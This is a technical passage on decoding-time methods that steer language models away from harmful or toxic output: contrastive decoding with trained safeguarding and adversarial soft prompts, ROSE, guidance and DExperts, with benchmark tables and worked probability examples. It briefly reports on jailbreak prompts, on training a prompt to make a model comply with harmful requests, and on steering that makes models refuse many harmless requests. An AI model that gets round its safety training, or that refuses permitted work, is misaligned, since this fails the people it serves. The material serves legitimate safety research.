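*Adversarial Contrastive Decoding* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the written prompts with soft prompts. A language model first converts each token of a prompt into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. In a soft prompt, training adjusts these vectors directly and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. The vectors are not limited to those of actual tokens, as they are in a written prompt, so the soft prompt no longer corresponds to any words.

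The method produces a safeguarding prompt, which should make the model refuse harmful requests, and an adversarial prompt, which should make it comply with them. The training has four steps:

1. ChatGPT writes 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests.
2. A version of Llama 2 without safety training answers each request three times, under a safe prompt, a harmful prompt and no system prompt. This gives 600 pairs of requests and answers.
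3. ChatGPT labels each answer as a refusal or as compliance.
4. Starting from the vectors of a written safe prompt and a written harmful one, training adjusts each soft prompt separately with the labelled answers.

For the safeguarding prompt, training minimises the sum of three terms, each averaged over the tokens of the answers:

- −log P(token), for refusals of harmful requests
- −log(1 − P(token)), for compliant answers to harmful requests
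- −log P(token), for answers to harmless requests

The first term makes refusals more likely, the second makes compliance less likely, and the third keeps the model answering ordinary questions. Training for the adversarial prompt swaps refusals and compliant answers in the first two terms but leaves the third unchanged. Both prompts should therefore lead to similar predictions on harmless requests, so the subtraction should change little there. DExperts benefits in the same way from training its expert and anti-expert on comments in the same style.

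Training took less than three minutes per model on one fast graphics processor. The source of the example answers hardly mattered, as harmless rates were 90% or more whether the answers came from the chat models Llama 2, Llama 3 or Guanaco.

Soft prompts fall between written prompts and trained anti-experts. Like anti-experts, they are trained on examples, so the developer doesn't have to find the right wording. But the training adjusts perhaps a few hundred thousand numbers instead of all the parameters of a second model, and the base model makes both predictions. However, the developer needs access to the model's internals, and each model needs its own pair of prompts. Like a written prompt, a soft prompt also mostly brings out behaviour that the model has already learned.

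### Trained prompts against written ones

The same team published further comparisons in *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The main experiment tested seven models on 100 harmful requests from each of five benchmarks: AdvBench, Malicious Instruct, HarmfulQA, DangerousQA and Beaver Test. In the table, the harmless rate is the percentage of answers that ChatGPT judged harmless, averaged over the five benchmarks. The two middle columns show Instructive Decoding, an earlier method that ROSE is closely modelled on. Instructive Decoding subtracts the prediction made either without a system prompt or with a written harmful one. Adversarial contrastive decoding (ACD) used the trained safe prompt, while all the other methods used a written one.

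| Model | Safe prompt only | Subtracting no prompt | Subtracting a written harmful prompt | ACD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, uncensored | 50.4 | 86.2 | 84.4 | 92.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, uncensored | 72.0 | 91.2 | 85.6 | 98.6 |
| Bloom 7B | 41.6 | 60.2 | 56.2 | 75.6 |
| Guanaco 7B | 72.6 | 81.4 | 83.0 | 92.2 |
| Guanaco 13B | 78.6 | 85.2 | 88.6 | 94.0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 92.2 | 97.6 | 97.2 | 97.2 |
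| Mistral 7B Instruct | 92.4 | 95.8 | 96.0 | 97.2 |
| Average | 71.4 | 85.4 | 84.4 | 92.4 |

"Uncensored" means the models learned to follow instructions from data without safety examples. ACD raised the average by 21 points over the safe prompt alone and by 7 points over the better of the two written contrasts. The written harmful prompt did no better on average than no prompt, as Alpaca's results would suggest.

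The judge was told to count refusals of harmful requests as harmless, so these rates don't measure the quality of the refusals. Some were odd. For example, the steered Llama 2 model refused to write a letter inciting violence, saying this would be "illegal and socially unbiased". The safe prompt asks for "socially unbiased" answers, so the subtraction may have pushed the prompt's wording into the reply.

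The 21 points reflect both a better safe prompt and the subtraction. Zhang and colleagues partly separated the two effects by swapping one prompt at a time on the uncensored models. The next table shows the harmless rates averaged over AdvBench, Malicious Instruct and HarmfulQA.

| Prompt for the main prediction | Prompt for the subtracted prediction | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written safe | Nothing subtracted | 46% | 72% |
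| Written safe | No prompt | 88% | 91% |
| Written safe | Written harmful | 82% | 86% |
| Written safe | Trained adversarial | 84% | 90% |
| Trained safeguarding | No prompt | 79% | 97% |
| Trained safeguarding | Written harmful | 88% | 98% |
| Trained safeguarding | Trained adversarial | 95% | 99% |
| No prompt | Trained adversarial | 17% | 17% |

In the last row, where the main prediction had no safe prompt, subtracting the adversarial prediction helped very little. Without a system prompt, these models tend to comply with harmful requests, as they do under the adversarial prompt. The two predictions are then too similar for their difference to favour a refusal.

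Training the safe prompt also helped more than training the harmful one. Replacing the written harmful prompt with a trained one added 1 point on Llama 2 and 4 on Llama 3, while replacing the written safe prompt added 6 and 12. Training both worked best, though on Llama 3 the gain over training only the safe prompt was about five answers in 300. On Llama 2, however, subtracting the prediction without a prompt worked better with the written safe prompt than with the trained one, so strengthening one prompt doesn't guarantee a better contrast.

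Zhang and colleagues report that the safeguarding prompt without subtraction was safer than the written prompt. Developers should compare ACD with this baseline, which would need only one prediction per token.

Better prompting also closes some of the gap without training. One method puts examples of refusals in the prompt, and averaged 71% on Llama 2 and 86% on Llama 3 over the same three benchmarks. ACD averaged 95% and 99%, higher than additional safety training of the model itself, which takes much more compute and averaged 84% and 94%.

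### Effects on general ability

ROSE barely changed the models' scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions that tests knowledge. Alpaca-7B rose from 47.7% to 47.9%, and Vicuna-7B from 43.8% to 43.9%. The models improved more on AlpacaEval, a set of about 800 everyday instructions, where ChatGPT compared their answers with reference answers. Alpaca's win rate rose from 37.3% to 43.2%, and Vicuna's from 48.2% to 52.8%.

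ROSE is a safety method, but it makes answers more helpful too. Its reverse prompt also tells the model to be unhelpful and to give wrong answers to questions it can't answer, so subtracting the prediction made under that prompt should favour more helpful replies. Zhong and colleagues suggest much the same explanation.

The evidence for ACD is more limited, covering three models with samples of 100 questions. Against answers from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, the win rate stayed at 83% for Llama 2, rose from 88% to 89% for Llama 3 and fell from 92% to 85% for Guanaco-7B. Truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, was unchanged for Llama 2 and Llama 3 and fell from 47% to 45% for Guanaco. These results rule out a collapse in quality, but the loss on Guanaco could be due to chance.

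Neither test includes many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which is where a method that encourages refusals is most likely to do damage.

### Models already trained for safety

ACD has little room to improve how recent chat models respond to plain harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8b-Instruct, both trained with RLHF. With the safe prompt alone, the two models gave three harmful answers to 600 requests, and with ACD they gave none.

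ROSE's gains on CValues were also smaller for some safety-trained models: 0.64 points for InternLM-chat-7B and 0.06 for Qwen-chat-7B, compared with about 3 to 4 points for models without such training. But Llama-2-7b-chat gained 3.74 points, about as much as Alpaca, and InternLM-chat-7B gained 3.7 on the Chinese part of SafetyBench. So safety training doesn't always remove the benefit, at least on questions the model still often gets wrong.

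In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B refused between 99.3% and 99.7% of malicious requests without any steering or system prompt, which leaves little room for improvement. They criticise ROSE for pushing models towards refusal whatever the user asks, although they didn't run it. They instead tested a contrast that always favours refusal. It raised the average refusal rate on malicious requests only from 99.5% to 99.9%, and it made the models refuse many more harmless requests.

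Steering helps more when something weakens a model's safety training. In the 2024 version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues tested Mistral 7B Instruct with two jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around safety training. Steering raised the share of harmless responses from 21% to 75% with one prompt and from 44% to 96% with the other. Zhong and colleagues also report that ROSE helped two safety-trained Llama models resist a jailbreak prompt. These tests used fixed, known prompts, so they don't show how well the methods would work against someone who adapted a prompt to defeat them.

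Further training can also weaken a model's safety unintentionally. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to play characters from films and history, and its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 95% to 73%, averaged over ten characters. Adding ROSE restored safety to about the original level, better than any other method in the comparison, but the model kept only about half of the role-play improvement from the training.

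Zhong and colleagues' tests hadn't revealed this kind of drawback because they measured how well a model answers as an ordinary assistant. ROSE strengthens the safe system prompt, which describes that kind of assistant, and this probably makes the model break character. The researchers who reported the drawback were promoting a rival method that changes the training itself. Their method kept the full improvement in role-play but raised the refusal rate only to 87%, so a developer would still have to choose between a safer model and one that stays in character.

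Subtracting only when needed could reduce such losses. In one setup in *CARE* (2025), a separate guard model checks each stretch of text as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct writes it. If the guard finds harmful content, the system deletes that stretch and rewrites it while subtracting the logits of an uncensored copy of Qwen.

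## The rules compared on one next-word choice

Self-debiasing, classifier-free guidance, DExperts and ROSE all compare an ordinary prediction with a prediction of unwanted text, but each uses a different formula to turn the comparison into new probabilities. A small example shows how each formula changes the probabilities of an insult, two harmless words and a nonsensical token.

Suppose the text so far is "Your answer is" and the vocabulary has only four tokens. The numbers are invented.

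| Next token | Ordinary prediction | Under the negative prompt | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| late | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| wrong | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| stupid | 0.199 | 0.5999 | 0.0999 |
| a nonsense token | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Only DExperts uses the last column. To keep the comparison simple, the example gives its anti-expert the same predictions that the base model makes under the negative prompt.

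Let P be a token's ordinary probability, P⁻ its probability in the unwanted prediction and P⁺ the expert's. Without truncation, each method gives the token this weight:

- Self-debiasing: P, multiplied by e^(λ(P − P⁻)) if P⁻ is larger than P
- Classifier-free guidance: P^(1+α) / (P⁻)^α
- DExperts: P × (P⁺ / P⁻)^α
- ROSE: P / (P⁻)^α

For "stupid", P − P⁻ is −0.4009. With λ = 10, self-debiasing multiplies 0.199 by e^(−4.009), or 0.018, which gives 0.0036. Guidance with α = 2 gives 0.199³ / 0.5999² = 0.0219. The other weights follow in the same way:

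| Next token | Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | Guidance, α = 1 | Guidance, α = 2 | DExperts, α = 2 | ROSE, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| late | 0.5000 | 1.2500 | 3.1250 | 3.1250 | 1.1180 |
| wrong | 0.3000 | 0.4500 | 0.6750 | 1.2000 | 0.6708 |
| stupid | 0.0036 | 0.0660 | 0.0219 | 0.0055 | 0.2569 |
| nonsense | 0.0010 | 0.0100 | 0.1000 | 0.0010 | 0.1000 |
| Sum | 0.8046 | 1.7760 | 3.9219 | 4.3315 | 2.1458 |

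Dividing each weight by the sum of its column gives the new probabilities:

| Next token | Ordinary | Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | Guidance, α = 1 | Guidance, α = 2 | DExperts, α = 2 | ROSE, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| late | 50% | 62.1% | 70.4% | 79.7% | 72.1% | 52.1% |
| wrong | 30% | 37.3% | 25.3% | 17.2% | 27.7% | 31.3% |
| stupid | 19.9% | 0.4% | 3.7% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 12.0% |
| nonsense | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 0.02% | 4.7% |

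Self-debiasing with λ = 10 and guidance with α = 2 suppress the insult about equally, so their side effects are easy to compare. Self-debiasing leaves "late" and "wrong" in their original ratio of 5 to 3, because Schick and colleagues designed it to scale down only the words that the negative prompt makes more likely. Guidance changes the ratio to about 4.6 to 1, even though "wrong" is inoffensive. The negative prompt lowers the probability of "late" more than that of "wrong", and guidance amplifies the difference.

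The example suits self-debiasing, which penalises a token strongly only when the difference between the two probabilities is large, as it is for "stupid". Guidance and DExperts depend on ratios, so they would penalise a rare insult as strongly as a common one with the same ratio. ROSE divides by a power of the unwanted probability alone, so its penalty weakens as an insult gets rarer. Suppose an insult had a probability of 0.2% ordinarily and 0.6% under the negative prompt. With α = 0.5 and the other tokens' weights as in the table, ROSE would raise its probability to about 1.3%.

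### How the formulas are related

Classifier-free guidance and the anti-expert-only version of DExperts are the same formula. Sanchez and colleagues write guidance as a step away from the negative prediction:

log P⁻ + γ(log P − log P⁻) = γ log P − (γ − 1) log P⁻

With γ = 1 + α, this becomes:

(1 + α) log P − α log P⁻

The anti-expert-only rule of Liu and colleagues is (1 + α)z − αz⁻. It uses logits instead of log probabilities, which makes no difference after the softmax. If the anti-expert is the base model under a negative prompt, this rule and guidance therefore give identical probabilities when γ = 1 + α. For "late", guidance with γ = 3 gives a weight of 0.2 × (0.5/0.2)³ = 3.125, the same as 0.5³/0.2² in the column for α = 2.

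Because γ = α + 1, settings from different papers are easier to compare. Liu and colleagues used α = 2, which equals γ = 3, the strength that voters liked best in the chat experiment. Mu and colleagues tested γ = 1.5, which is only α = 0.5. The measured side effects are harder to compare, because a trained anti-expert also reflects the style of its training text.

ROSE looks like guidance with the factor (1 + α) left out, and this omission matters more than it seems to. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) writes many contrastive methods as one score with two weights, a log P − b log P⁻. The score can be rearranged:

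(a − b) log P + b(log P − log P⁻)

The weight b sets the strength of the contrast. The difference a − b acts like an inverse temperature, so a value below 1 flattens the ordinary prediction and gives unlikely tokens a larger share of the probability. In guidance, a − b is always 1. *Detoxification for LLM* explains that the extra factor is meant to separate the contrast from the overall scale of the logits.

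In ROSE, a − b is 1 − α. With α = 0.5, ROSE is the same as guidance with α = 1 followed by a temperature of 2. Each ROSE weight in the table is therefore the square root of the guidance weight for α = 1 (√1.25 = 1.118, and √0.066 = 0.257). This is why "stupid" has a probability of 12.0% under ROSE but only 3.7% under guidance.

ROSE therefore changes the probabilities even when the two prompts lead to identical predictions, whereas guidance would leave the ordinary prediction unchanged. ROSE with α = 0.5 would then take the square root of every probability, which raises "stupid" from 19.9% to 25.7% and the nonsense token from 0.1% to 1.8%.

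More generally, for any α below 1, ROSE matches guidance with γ = 1/(1 − α) at temperature γ. Zhong and colleagues used α = 0.5 for written answers (γ = 2) and α = 0.7 for multiple-choice tests (γ ≈ 3.3). From α = 1 upward, no guidance strength matches, because the subtraction has cancelled the ordinary prediction's weight. This may partly explain why their model scored lower on a multiple-choice test at α = 1.1 than at α = 0.7.

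### The rise of the nonsense token

With α = 2, guidance makes the nonsense token about 25 times more likely than it was without guidance. Its ordinary probability is ten times its probability under the negative prompt, so each unit of α multiplies its weight by 10. The weight of "late", a good word here, grows by a factor of only 2.5 per unit.

The difference between 0.1% and 0.01% probably means very little. The token is a poor fit here at either probability, and a slight rewording of the prompt could reverse the two figures. But a formula based on ratios treats a tenfold difference between tiny probabilities the same as one between large ones.

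If every step had these probabilities, a 20-token continuation would contain at least one nonsense token 40% of the time under guidance, compared with 2% without steering. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, most of them unsuitable at any given step. Replacing the single nonsense token with 100 tokens, each a hundredth as likely in both predictions, leaves their combined share under guidance at 2.5%. Under ROSE, the same change raises their share from 4.7% to 33%, because flattening shifts probability from a few likely tokens to many unlikely ones.

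Truncating before the subtraction solves the problem in this example. The nucleus with p = 0.9 contains "late", "wrong" and "stupid", which together have 99.9% of the ordinary probability. Mu and colleagues' plausibility threshold keeps the same three words, since its cutoff is 5%, a tenth of the highest word probability (50%). Guidance with α = 2 then gives "late" 81.8%, "wrong" 17.7% and "stupid" 0.6%.

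Mu and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold departs from the probabilistic interpretation of guidance. They justify it on practical grounds, arguing that the decoder should avoid any token that is improbable under the ordinary prompt, even if the token is far more probable under that prompt than under the negative one.

Truncating after the subtraction is less reliable. With α = 2, a nucleus of 0.9 applied to the steered probabilities keeps only "late" and "wrong", which is an even better result. But with α = 3, "late" and "wrong" together have 89.8% and the nonsense token has 10.2%, so the nucleus must include the nonsense token to reach 90%. It still excludes the insult.

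A non-toxic expert also helps. DExperts adjusts a token's weight by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's. Both give the nonsense token 0.01%, so the ratio is 1, the token's weight stays at 0.001, and rescaling reduces its probability to 0.02%. The ratio of "late" to "wrong" becomes 2.6 to 1, a smaller change than under guidance with the same α, because the expert gives "wrong" a high probability.

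This protection depends on the two experts making similar errors about rare tokens. If the expert gave the nonsense token 0.1% while the anti-expert gave it 0.01%, DExperts would raise its probability to about 2.3%. Two small models trained on different comments could easily differ by that much on a token that is rare in their training data, so DExperts needs truncation as well.

### Greedy decoding hides the problem

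ROSE has no truncation, and in the example it makes the nonsense token 47 times as likely, raising its probability from 0.1% to 4.7%. Zhong and colleagues could still get fluent answers because they decoded greedily. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, and the nonsense token is still far less likely than "late". Greedy decoding also doesn't need the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, because the softmax can't change which token has the highest score. *Guiding Image Captioning Models Toward More Specific Captions* (2023), which applies guidance to picture captions, leaves it out for this reason.

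The flattening in ROSE also has no effect on greedy decoding, because temperature never changes the order of the tokens. Given the same text so far, greedy ROSE with α = 0.5 picks the same token as greedy guidance with γ = 2.

At high strengths, greedy decoding fails too. With guidance, the nonsense token overtakes "late" at α = 4.5, or γ = 5.5. With ROSE it does so at α = 0.82, not far above the 0.7 that Zhong and colleagues used. These thresholds could be higher or lower with other probabilities. The output would give no warning of the failure, because it looks normal below the threshold.

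Greedy decoding can also hide the benefit of steering. "Late" is already the most likely token in the ordinary prediction, and a greedy decoder picks it both without steering and with every method in the table. Steering affects greedy output only when it changes which token ranks first.

Beam search falls between the two. With three beams, the number Schick and colleagues used, the decoder would keep "late", "wrong" and "stupid" as candidates after self-debiasing. After guidance with α = 2, it would keep the nonsense token instead of "stupid". The nonsense token would usually drop out later, unless the text that follows it is very predictable.

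A developer who uses the published ROSE algorithm but samples the next word, as many chat applications do, should therefore add truncation and restore the factor (1 + α).

### Steering words is not the same as steering texts

The formula for guidance starts from a distribution over whole texts. Sanchez and colleagues want each complete text to have a probability proportional to:

P(text)^γ / P⁻(text)^(γ−1)

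A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens, so this expression splits into one factor per token. A decoder that applies the formula at each step must also rescale the results to sum to one, which can change the distribution over texts. Sanchez and colleagues go from the formula for whole texts to the one for single tokens using proportionality signs, which leave out this rescaling.

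It does matter. To draw a token, the decoder has to divide the weights by their sum, which depends on the words already written. Calling the sums Z₁, Z₂ and so on, the probability of a text under word-by-word steering is:

weight of the whole text / (Z₁ × Z₂ × …)

The whole-text rule divides every text's score by the same number. The two rules agree only if the product of the next-word rule's sums is the same for every text. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves this condition for the simpler case of low-temperature sampling.

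Suppose a text begins "He is a" and two more words will follow. The first is "total" or "young", each with a probability of 50%, and the negative prompt doesn't change that, because neither word is offensive. After "total", the model writes "idiot" 90% of the time and "stranger" 10%. After "young", it writes "idiot" 10% of the time and "doctor" 90%. Under the negative prompt, "idiot" has a probability of 90% after either word. With γ = 2, the weight of a whole text is its ordinary probability squared, divided by its probability under the negative prompt:

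| Text | Ordinary | Negative prompt | Weight | Whole-text rule | Word by word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| total idiot | 45% | 45% | 0.45 | 9.9% | 45.0% |
| total stranger | 5% | 5% | 0.05 | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| young idiot | 5% | 45% | 0.0056 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| young doctor | 45% | 5% | 4.05 | 88.9% | 49.9% |

The whole-text rule reduces insults from 50% to 10%. Steering word by word reduces them only to 45%.

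The predictions with and without the negative prompt agree on the first word, so the word-by-word rule changes nothing there, and half of all texts begin with "total". The rule also changes nothing after "total", because the insult is the expected continuation in both predictions. After "young" the predictions differ sharply, and the two second words have weights of 0.011 and 8.1, which sum to 8.11. Under the whole-text rule, this large sum makes texts begin with "young" more often. The word-by-word rule divides by the sum after the first word has been chosen, so the sum doesn't affect that choice.

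The gap narrows if the negative prompt also makes the model more likely to choose a first word that leads to the insult. With that prompt, the model might give "total" 80% and "young" 20% at the first step. Word-by-word steering would then choose "total" only 20% of the time, and insults would fall to 18%. The whole-text rule would now reduce them to 3%, so a gap remains.

Word-by-word steering can also be too strong. Suppose that "young" is always followed by "doctor", and that the negative prompt makes each insulting text ten times as likely relative to the harmless ones. With the other ordinary probabilities unchanged, "total stranger" has a probability of 8.4% under the whole-text rule but only 5.2% under word-by-word steering. Because "total" usually leads to an insult, word-by-word steering lowers its probability too much, which makes the harmless "total stranger" too rare as well.

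### Theoretical work on the gap

Researchers first studied the gap in image generation, where guidance originated. *Progress by Pieces* (2025) says that guidance generally does not sample from the reweighted distribution, and *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) treats this as an established result. In masked diffusion, which fills in hidden tokens in any order, *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion* (2025) shows that guidance reaches the intended distribution exactly when there is only one token to fill in. So the two-word example above is about the smallest in which the rules can disagree.

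*Cola2* (2026), about a system that generates text partly by diffusion, derives the guidance formula for a single decoding state but states that this does not guarantee the same result for the complete output.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) examines the same gap for sharpening, which raises a model's probabilities to a power greater than 1 to favour its most likely answers. Lowering the temperature sharpens each token separately, while power sampling sharpens whole texts. According to the paper, power sampling favours tokens with a few very likely continuations, and a low temperature favours tokens with many unlikely ones.

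For example, suppose a text can begin with word A, which has a probability of 40% and one possible continuation, or word B, which has a probability of 60% spread evenly over six continuations. Squaring the probabilities of the first words gives A a share of 31%. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts gives A 73%, because each text that begins with B has a probability of only 10%. Guidance also raises the ordinary probability to a power, so it has the same tendency to favour words that leave many continuations open, on top of any effect of the negative prediction.

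*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies GPT-2's predictions for "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", which should favour people who are both physicists and authors. Multiplying token by token gave too much probability to "a great guy", because "a" is a likely next word after both prompts. Multiplying the probabilities of whole texts favoured answers such as "Carl Sagan".

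They then compared both scores with GPT-2's probabilities after "My favorite physicist and author is". Over 200 completions, the whole-text scores correlated with these probabilities at 0.958 and the token-level scores at 0.090, which is indistinguishable from zero. All 200 completions came from a search guided by the token-level scores, so the correlations describe a selected set. The experiment also multiplies two wanted predictions, whereas detoxification divides by an unwanted one. But separate rescaling at each step causes the mismatch in both.

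Calculating the whole-text distribution exactly is impossible in practice. The correct probability of the next token depends on a sum over all possible completions, as *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) explains for sharpening. *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models* (2024) puts the number of terms at N^L for a vocabulary of N tokens and a text of L tokens. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so a 20-token continuation would need roughly 10^94 terms.

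Chan and colleagues approximate the distribution with sequential Monte Carlo, and *Power-SMC* (2026) does the same for power sampling. The decoder generates several texts in parallel and gives each one a weight that corrects for the rescaling. When the weights become too unequal, it copies the texts with high weights and drops those with low weights.

In the example with "total" and "young", each text's correction is the product of its sums. Texts beginning with "total" get a weight of 1, and those beginning with "young" get 8.11. Half of the texts begin with each word, so weighting gives "total" a share of 1/9.11, or 11%, as the whole-text rule requires.

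Chan and colleagues tested their method with ten parallel texts on database queries, arithmetic, word sorting, exam questions and structured documents. Combining two prompts by multiplying their probabilities or taking the lower one usually gave better results than the better prompt alone, except on the exam questions. With these two ways of combining prompts, accuracy was mostly higher when the method approximated the whole-text distribution more closely. They didn't test subtraction or measure toxicity, so the benefit for detoxification is a plausible guess. The extra computation could also be used for a simpler method, which is to write several texts and keep the least toxic.

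The whole-text distribution is also not always better. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compares top-k and nucleus sampling with versions that rescale once over whole texts, using the Pythia language models. The whole-text versions did worse in most configurations, and the researchers conclude that the distortion from rescaling at each step is an important feature of the usual methods. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) examines how power sampling can fail on reasoning problems.

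*Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models* (2026) justifies guidance differently. It covers how to choose the next token if the ordinary model will write everything after it, and connects the answer to a weighted sum of guidance terms. This justification doesn't require the finished texts to follow the whole-text formula, but the best choice still depends on what text is likely to follow each token.

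Researchers measured the toxicity reductions of guidance-like methods by running the word-by-word rules, so those results don't depend on any of these derivations. But a developer can't predict from the formula alone how much a given strength will reduce toxicity. In the two-word example, γ = 2 removes four fifths of the insults under the whole-text rule and one tenth under the word-by-word rule that a decoder applies.

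## Adjusting the strength to the context and the user

The methods described so far apply one fixed strength to every text, although most texts are unlikely to become toxic. In the DExperts experiment, only about 3% of GPT-2's continuations of harmless prompts were toxic, so a fixed strength mostly alters text that needed no correction. Self-debiasing limits this by penalising only words that the description makes more likely, but its λ is also fixed.

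A fixed strength also boosts words too much for small reductions in risk. Guidance multiplies a word's weight by a power of p(w)/q(w), where p is the ordinary prediction and q is the prediction for a toxic text. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals the factor by which the word reduces the risk of toxicity. A word that cuts the risk from 1% to 0.1% therefore gets the same boost as one that cuts it from 50% to 5%, although the 1% risk was hardly worth correcting.

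### The exact distribution for non-toxic text

Let c mean that the finished text is toxic, and let π (pi) be the probability of c given the text so far. Every text either turns out toxic or doesn't, so the ordinary prediction is a weighted average of the two cases:

p(w) = π · q(w) + (1 − π) · p(w | not c)

Solving for the last term gives the next-word distribution for text that won't be toxic:

p(w | not c) = (p(w) − π · q(w)) / (1 − π)

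The table applies this to the earlier example, "Your answer is", with the negative prompt's prediction as q.

| Next token | Ordinary | π = 0.01 | π = 0.1 | π = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| late | 50% | 50.3% | 53.3% | 62.9% |
| wrong | 30% | 30.1% | 31.1% | 34.3% |
| stupid | 19.9% | 19.5% | 15.4% | 2.7% |
| nonsense | 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.11% | 0.14% |

As π approaches 0, the correction vanishes. No word's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1/(1 − π), because the formula only subtracts from p(w) before it rescales. At π = 0.3 this limit is 1.43, whereas guidance with α = 2 made the nonsense token 25 times as likely.

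Exact conditioning also makes steering word by word equivalent to filtering whole texts. In the earlier two-word example, half of all texts ended in "idiot", and 90% of those began with "total". With π = 0.5, the formula lowers the probability of "total" from 50% to 10%. After "total", π is 0.9 and every toxic text continues with "idiot", so that word gets a probability of zero. The result is 10% "total stranger" and 90% "young doctor", the same as generating many texts and discarding the insults.

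This requires the true q and π, which a decoder doesn't have. A negative prompt only approximates how toxic texts continue, and it may make toxic words too likely. With π = 0.4 in the table's example, "stupid" would get a negative probability, which the decoder would have to replace with zero. If a negative prompt makes a slur fifty times as likely, any π above 2% bans the slur. An error in either q or π can therefore make the correction much too strong or too weak.

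### Estimating the risk during image generation

Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, applied exact conditioning to image generators. Because these models change a picture in small steps, the formula becomes ordinary negative guidance with a strength of:

λ₀ · π / (1 − π)

The user sets the constant λ₀. At π = 1% the strength is about a hundredth of λ₀, at 50% it equals λ₀, and at 90% it is nine times λ₀.

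The estimate of π starts from a guess, which was 1% in most of the experiments. At each step, the model predicts a slightly cleaner picture both with and without the negative prompt. The method compares the new picture with the two predictions:

log π (new) = log π (old) + log p(new picture | old picture, c) − log p(new picture | old picture)

π rises if the new picture is closer to the prediction with the negative prompt and falls if it is closer to the other prediction. This adds little computation, since guidance needs both predictions anyway. The raw estimate fluctuates, so Koulischer and colleagues reduce each change to between about a fifth and a third of its size and keep π between a minimum and a maximum. They usually also add a small constant that raises π when the two predictions are similar.

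For text, the same update would multiply π by q(w)/p(w) after each word. If π were 10%, "stupid" would raise it to 30% and "late" would lower it to 4%. Five words like "late" in a row would lower π from 10% to 0.1%, and the method would then barely penalise an insult. A version for text would therefore need a minimum too, but Koulischer and colleagues tested only images.

Their main experiments used generators of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small photographs (CIFAR10), and removed four classes of picture from each, one at a time. The unwanted prediction came from a second model trained only on the forbidden class, much like an anti-expert. At settings that let very few forbidden pictures through, the dynamic method preserved picture quality and the balance of the other classes better than constant guidance or Safe Latent Diffusion, an earlier method with a variable strength.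 At looser settings, Safe Latent Diffusion could give better pictures.

One experiment tested whether guidance switches off when it has nothing to remove, using five prompts for Stable Diffusion 2 and 32 images for each setting. One prompt described a British breakfast, with "Egg, sausage" as the related negative prompt and "The view of a skyline" as the unrelated one. With unrelated negative prompts, the estimated π was orders of magnitude lower and most pictures hardly changed. Constant guidance with the skyline prompt, however, altered a teacup in the breakfast picture.

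They scored this by measuring how similar each guided picture was to the unguided one, then subtracting the similarity under the related prompt from that under the unrelated prompt. A higher score means that guidance acted more selectively. The dynamic method averaged 0.052 and constant guidance 0.012. (The paper prints 0.007 for constant guidance, but that doesn't match its five individual scores.)

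This evidence is about images, and only a small part of it involves written prompts. Koulischer and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each prompt and didn't use an object detector to check whether the eggs were gone. They also warn that users lose some control, because raising λ₀ doesn't always change the picture more.

### Looking ahead in text

Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, apply exact conditioning to text by estimating where each possible next word would lead:

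p(w | not c) ∝ p(w) · p(not c | text so far, w)

By Bayes' rule, this is the same distribution as before. The last factor is an average over every possible continuation, which is impossible to compute with the language model itself. For this calculation, TRACE therefore replaces the language model with a hidden Markov model, which moves through a chain of hidden states and produces one token from each. Weng and colleagues train the hidden Markov model once on text generated by the language model. They also give each token in the vocabulary a weight between 0 and 1, and estimate the probability that a text is non-toxic by multiplying the weights of its tokens. With these two simplifications, TRACE can compute the average exactly, and generation takes only about 10% longer.

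They tested it on RealToxicityPrompts, with 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 Large and 1,000 for Google's Gemma-2B.

| Model | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct three-word runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.254 | 25.57 | 0.86 |
| GPT-2 Large, DPO | 0.026 | 21.59 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2 Large, TRACE | 0.026 | 27.51 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2B, unsteered | 0.23 | 15.75 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2B, TRACE | 0.02 | 17.68 | 0.85 |

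On GPT-2, TRACE cut toxicity probability by 90% and raised perplexity by 8%. Further training with DPO reduced toxicity by the same amount but made the text less varied.

The paper also lists a toxicity probability of 0.128 for DExperts, but that figure comes from the 2021 experiment, in which unsteered GPT-2 scored 0.520. The same model scores 0.254 in this paper, probably because Perspective changed in between, so the two methods can't be ranked from these numbers.

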